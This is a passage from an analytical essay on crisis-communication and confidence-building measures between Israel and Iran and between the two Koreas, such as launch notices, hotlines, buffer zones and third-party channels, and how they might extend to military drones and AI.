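The group broke up over Israel's nuclear weapons. Egypt wanted Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it would have to give up any such weapons. Israel wanted peace and practical measures first. The delegates had agreed to settle every issue before adopting any text, so they could not adopt a finished text on naval signals until they agreed on one about nuclear weapons.

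At the Tunis session in December 1994, Egypt proposed wording that would commit every country in the region to joining the treaty in the near future, and Israel refused. Egypt was trying to slow the practical work by September 1995, when experts met in Amman to plan the security centres at what turned out to be the group's last formal meeting.

The former delegates still disagree about who was responsible. Israelis told Notte and Kane that Egypt had wrecked the talks, while Egyptians said Israel had never intended to discuss disarmament. Others blame the murder of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995 and the decline of the peace process after it. Rabin's death may have prevented the talks from resuming, but it can't have stopped them, because it came about six weeks after the last meeting.

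Egypt's position was understandable, because Israel would have had little reason to discuss its arsenal once it had the notices and hotlines it wanted. But because of the linkage, even measures nobody objected to went unused. Talks on military AI could fail in the same way if one government insisted on discussing nuclear weapons before drones.

Iran took no part because the organisers did not invite it. Yet press reports from 1995 said Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, had offered to consider the treaty two years after Israel made peace with every country in the region, including Iran. Iranian, Israeli and Arab diplomats attended informal consultations in Switzerland in 2013, but these ended after five rounds without an agreement.

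### Israel and Iran after the 2026 war

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, which rules out some of the measures India and Pakistan use. It could not promise to report an accident with a nuclear weapon without implying that it had one. Even giving notice of a missile test would be awkward. In December 2019 Israel's defence ministry announced a test of a "rocket propulsion system" minutes after the launch, and Iran's foreign minister called it a nuclear missile aimed at Iran.

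A pledge on AI in nuclear command would be easier to word, because Israel could declare that no machine should decide on any state's use of nuclear weapons without mentioning any weapons of its own. It has shown little interest in doing so through the United Nations, where Israel and North Korea voted against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

The lack of diplomatic relations creates a different problem. India and Pakistan send launch notices through their high commissions, but Israel and Iran have no embassies in each other's capitals. Iran does not recognise Israel, and its leaders would probably see signing an agreement alongside Israel as recognition. Saudi Arabia had a similar but milder fear in the 1990s, that regional agreements would normalise relations with Israel before there was peace.

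The two countries are also still in conflict. They fought for twelve days in June 2025, until the United States and Qatar mediated a ceasefire. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran together and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire between Washington and Tehran in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed in July. By late November talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and American and Iranian forces were exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

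On 4 December CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that President Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. A day later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Tehran would return to diplomacy with Washington if its demands were met, but was also prepared for a new war (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*). Iran has no nuclear weapons, so a misread Iranian launch could not be a nuclear attack, but Iran cannot be as confident that an Israeli launch is not nuclear.

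More is public about Israel's military AI than about Iran's. The best-known evidence is reporting on the decision-support systems Israel used to choose targets in Gaza. China's state security minister has cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran, but he is not a neutral source and did not distinguish Israeli systems from American ones.

Iran's use of drones is much better documented than its use of AI. US forces said that on 29 November and 3 December they destroyed two Iranian sea drones during attempts to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News describes the craft as unmanned, which could mean that an operator was steering them by radio. A mine is an autonomous weapon in the sense that, once in place, it attacks ships without further human action, but it contains no AI.

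### The Korean agreement of 2018

North and South Korea went further than the Middle Eastern governments, because they carried out much of what they signed. Their military agreement of 19 September 2018 created buffer zones on land, at sea and in the air along the Military Demarcation Line, which has divided the peninsula since the armistice of 1953. Its main rules were:

- Neither army would hold artillery drills, or field exercises by a regiment or larger force, within five kilometres of the line.
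- In a buffer zone at sea, both sides would cover the barrels of naval and coastal guns and close their gun ports.
- Aeroplanes would stay 20 km from the line in the west and 40 km in the east. Drones would stay 10 km away in the west and 15 km in the east.
- A side that needed to fly closer, for example to fight a fire or evacuate a patient, would notify the other first.
- Forces on land and at sea would give repeated warnings, then fire warning shots, before attacking an intruder.

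The two armies also removed some guard posts. The Korean text names drones, unlike the 1996 rules for the India–China border. The sequence of warnings could also apply to an armed robot, because each side could watch whether the robot followed it.

The agreement's flight limits kept aircraft apart, but they also prevented South Korea from flying reconnaissance drones close enough to see North Korean artillery. When North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit in November 2023, Seoul suspended the limits so that it could resume surveillance near the border, as The Standard's *South Korea to restore pact curbing military activity on North Korean border* describes. North Korea then said it would no longer observe any of the agreement, and South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024.

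In August 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore the agreement (Associated Press, in Daily Sabah, 2025). This became more urgent in January 2026, when North Korea accused the South of flying several drones into its airspace. The following month the South's unification minister expressed regret and said Seoul would try to bring back the no-fly zones to prevent more unauthorised flights (Ji, 2026, *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone*).

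South Korea could restore its own limits without a North Korean signature, but it needs the United States to cooperate. The limits would also affect American reconnaissance aircraft (Financial News, *U.S. has not agreed to restoring inter-Korean no-fly zone*, 2026). The two Koreas do not appear to have restored the agreement by late 2026. In November, Bosack reported in *Why Seoul still hasn’t succeeded in turning the DMZ into a ‘peace zone’* (2026) that South Korean officials were frustrated by the lack of progress on a broader plan for the border.

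The two Koreas no longer agree on where the line between them is. After mines injured three South Korean soldiers in September, Seoul again proposed military talks to establish the line's exact position (Park (2026), in *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*). A retired general who once negotiated with the North says that no agreed line remains (Park (2026), in *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*). Engineers who programme a drone to stay 10 km from the line therefore have the same problem as those on the India–China border, because the two armies may use different maps.

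Both Koreas are working on more capable drones. North Korean state media said in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones that used AI, but published nothing showing what the AI did. In November 2026, days after Kim attended a drone exhibition, South Korea opened a new agency for drones and defences against them (Park, 2026, *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*). South Korea also tested armed sentry robots on the border in 2010, and accounts differ on whether they could fire without a soldier's approval.

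### Which launches North Korea announces

North Korea often announces satellite launches but almost never missile tests. It gave no warning of its first attempt to launch a satellite, in 1998. Before its attempts in 2009, 2012 and 2016, it gave launch dates to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency. In 2023 and 2024 it sent notices to Japan's coast guard.

North Korea and Japan have no diplomatic relations, but launch notices do not require them. The International Maritime Organization and its partners divide the world's seas into 21 areas, each with one country that broadcasts warnings to ships. Japan does this for the waters around Korea, so a North Korean official can send Tokyo the coordinates where rocket stages may fall as a routine matter of safety at sea.

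North Korea has a political reason to give notice of its satellite launches. The UN Security Council forbids it to launch anything with ballistic missile technology, including satellites, and a notice supports its claim to have an ordinary space programme. It has no such reason to announce missile tests, and it also wants to show that it can fire from mobile launchers without warning. In October 2022 it fired a missile over Japan unannounced, and the Japanese government told residents in the north to take shelter.

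The satellite notices have not been fully reliable. In November 2023 North Korea announced a launch window that began at midnight, then launched more than an hour early. A radar crew relying on the notice would have seen a rocket when none was due. But the crew would still have known to expect a launch that week and where the stages would fall, so the notice was probably better than none.

Criticism did not stop North Korea from giving notice of its launches. When an IMO committee condemned the launches in mid-2023, North Korea replied that it might stop giving notice, but it sent another notice that August. China reacted similarly when 41 governments criticised its missile notice in 2026, and the North Korean case suggests that a state may still give notice after an angry reply.

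### Hotlines that one side stops answering

North Korea has repeatedly cut or stopped answering the telephone lines between the two Koreas to show displeasure. It cut them in February 2016 and reopened them in January 2018. It cut them again in June 2020, over leaflets activists had sent across the border by balloon. The lines reopened in July 2021, but North Korea stopped answering in August and resumed in October. It stopped answering again in April 2023.

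Later that year Kim declared an end to dialogue and called South Korea his main enemy. *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy* (Pietrewicz, 2026) describes how Lee's government reorganised its unification ministry to help revive contact. In October 2026 Seoul was still offering talks through public statements, which suggests that the direct lines remained out of use.

These cuts make the Korean hotlines less useful for accidents than the line between Indian and Pakistani generals, which survived the fighting of 2025. If a South Korean drone strays north, the officer who calls to explain may get no answer, and he won't know whether the silence has anything to do with the drone.

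Another telephone line has lasted longer. It connects the North Korean army at Panmunjom, on the border, with the UN Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice on the southern side. In October 2024, while refusing to speak to South Korea, North Korea gave the US military advance notice that it would cut roads and fortify its side of the border. It said the notice was meant to prevent misjudgment and accidental conflict.

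The UN Command can also investigate incidents. In December 2022, five North Korean drones entered the South, and South Korea sent drones north in response. The Command concluded that both sides had broken the armistice. North Korea does not accept the Command as neutral, but this finding was harder to dismiss because it also went against South Korea, the Command's own ally. Bosack (2026) argues in *How the UN Command can help avert conflict with North Korea over drones* that the Command could help with later drone incidents too.

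### Sending notices without recognition

Several routes let a government inform a rival without meeting it, signing anything with it or acknowledging it as a state.

| Route | Where governments have used it | What it could carry about autonomous weapons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third state | Iran warned Qatar before firing at a US base there in June 2025 | A report of a stray drone, or a question about one | Delay, and the third state learns everything |
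| The UN Command | North Korea's message about border works in 2024 | A stray drone, or a drone exercise near the line | North Korea regards it as American |
| Public warnings to ships and aircraft | North Korea's satellite launches | The dates and area of a drone trial, or a mined area | The warning need not say what the hazard is |
| A declaration by one government | The Israeli admiral's order to his captains | How drones will behave when they meet foreign forces | Rivals can check only visible behaviour |

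Public warnings are the easiest measure to extend to these rivals. If Iran planned a trial of uncrewed boats in the Gulf, it would send the coordinates to Pakistan, which broadcasts warnings for that area. Israel would send a warning about the eastern Mediterranean to Spain. Neither would have to contact the other, and a neighbour could check whether the boats kept to the announced area and dates. An ordinary warning of "hazardous operations" would not disclose whether the boats were autonomous, but an observer could rarely verify that anyway.

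A third state is better suited to handling incidents. Pakistan, which mediated between Washington and Tehran, hosted Iran's president in June (KSL's *Iranian president lands in Pakistan*), so it already has the contacts. Whether a relayed message arrives in time depends on the weapon. An attack drone flying at 180 km/h takes more than five hours to cover the roughly 1,000 km between Iran and Israel, while a ballistic missile takes about twelve minutes. If a software fault launched an Iranian drone, a message through Islamabad could reach Israel well before the drone did, but a message about a missile would probably arrive too late.

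The distances are shorter in Korea. A drone flying at 100 km/h would take about 24 minutes to cover the 40 km from the border to Seoul. The UN Command could pass on a short warning in that time if its duty officer had standing permission to send it, but not if the message first had to go to Washington for approval.

Declarations need no communication channel. Either Korea could announce that it was again keeping its drones 10 km from the line, and the other could check this by radar. *Crisis Prevention Centers as Confidence Building Measures*, an older proposal for north-east Asia, would put a communications office in each country and add a regional hub, which might at first be unofficial. This would not require a regional security treaty, but North Korea would have to staff its office and answer messages, which it now refuses to do for South Korea.

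### What would a state that relies on surprise gain from notice?

Israel and the United States killed Iran's leaders in the opening strikes of the 2026 war. A government planning such an attack will not announce its drones, and it may not want to announce exercises if it hopes to use one as cover. North Korea hides its launchers so that they can survive a first strike, and Israel believes that uncertainty about its arsenal deters its enemies. Each of these governments would lose an advantage by issuing a notice that reveals what a weapon can do.

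Even so, these governments do not always want surprise. Iran warned Qatar in June 2025 because it wanted to retaliate for American strikes without starting a larger war, and Trump publicly thanked Iran for the early notice. North Korea announced its border works because it did not want American troops to mistake them for an attack. Both governments had more to fear from a misunderstanding than from losing surprise. A government whose drone has malfunctioned could have the same reason to give warning, since it gains nothing from retaliation for an attack it never ordered.

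Ambiguity about who launched an attack is harder to overcome than secrecy. On 26 November 2026 a drone attack on a Kuwaiti military site killed two Italians. Iran denied responsibility, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* for that day. A government cannot report a malfunction without admitting that the drone was its own. Iran supplies and supports armed groups across the region, and these groups are useful to it partly because it can deny their attacks. If Iran regularly identified its own stray drones, its later denials would be easier to test, because other governments would ask why it had said nothing this time.
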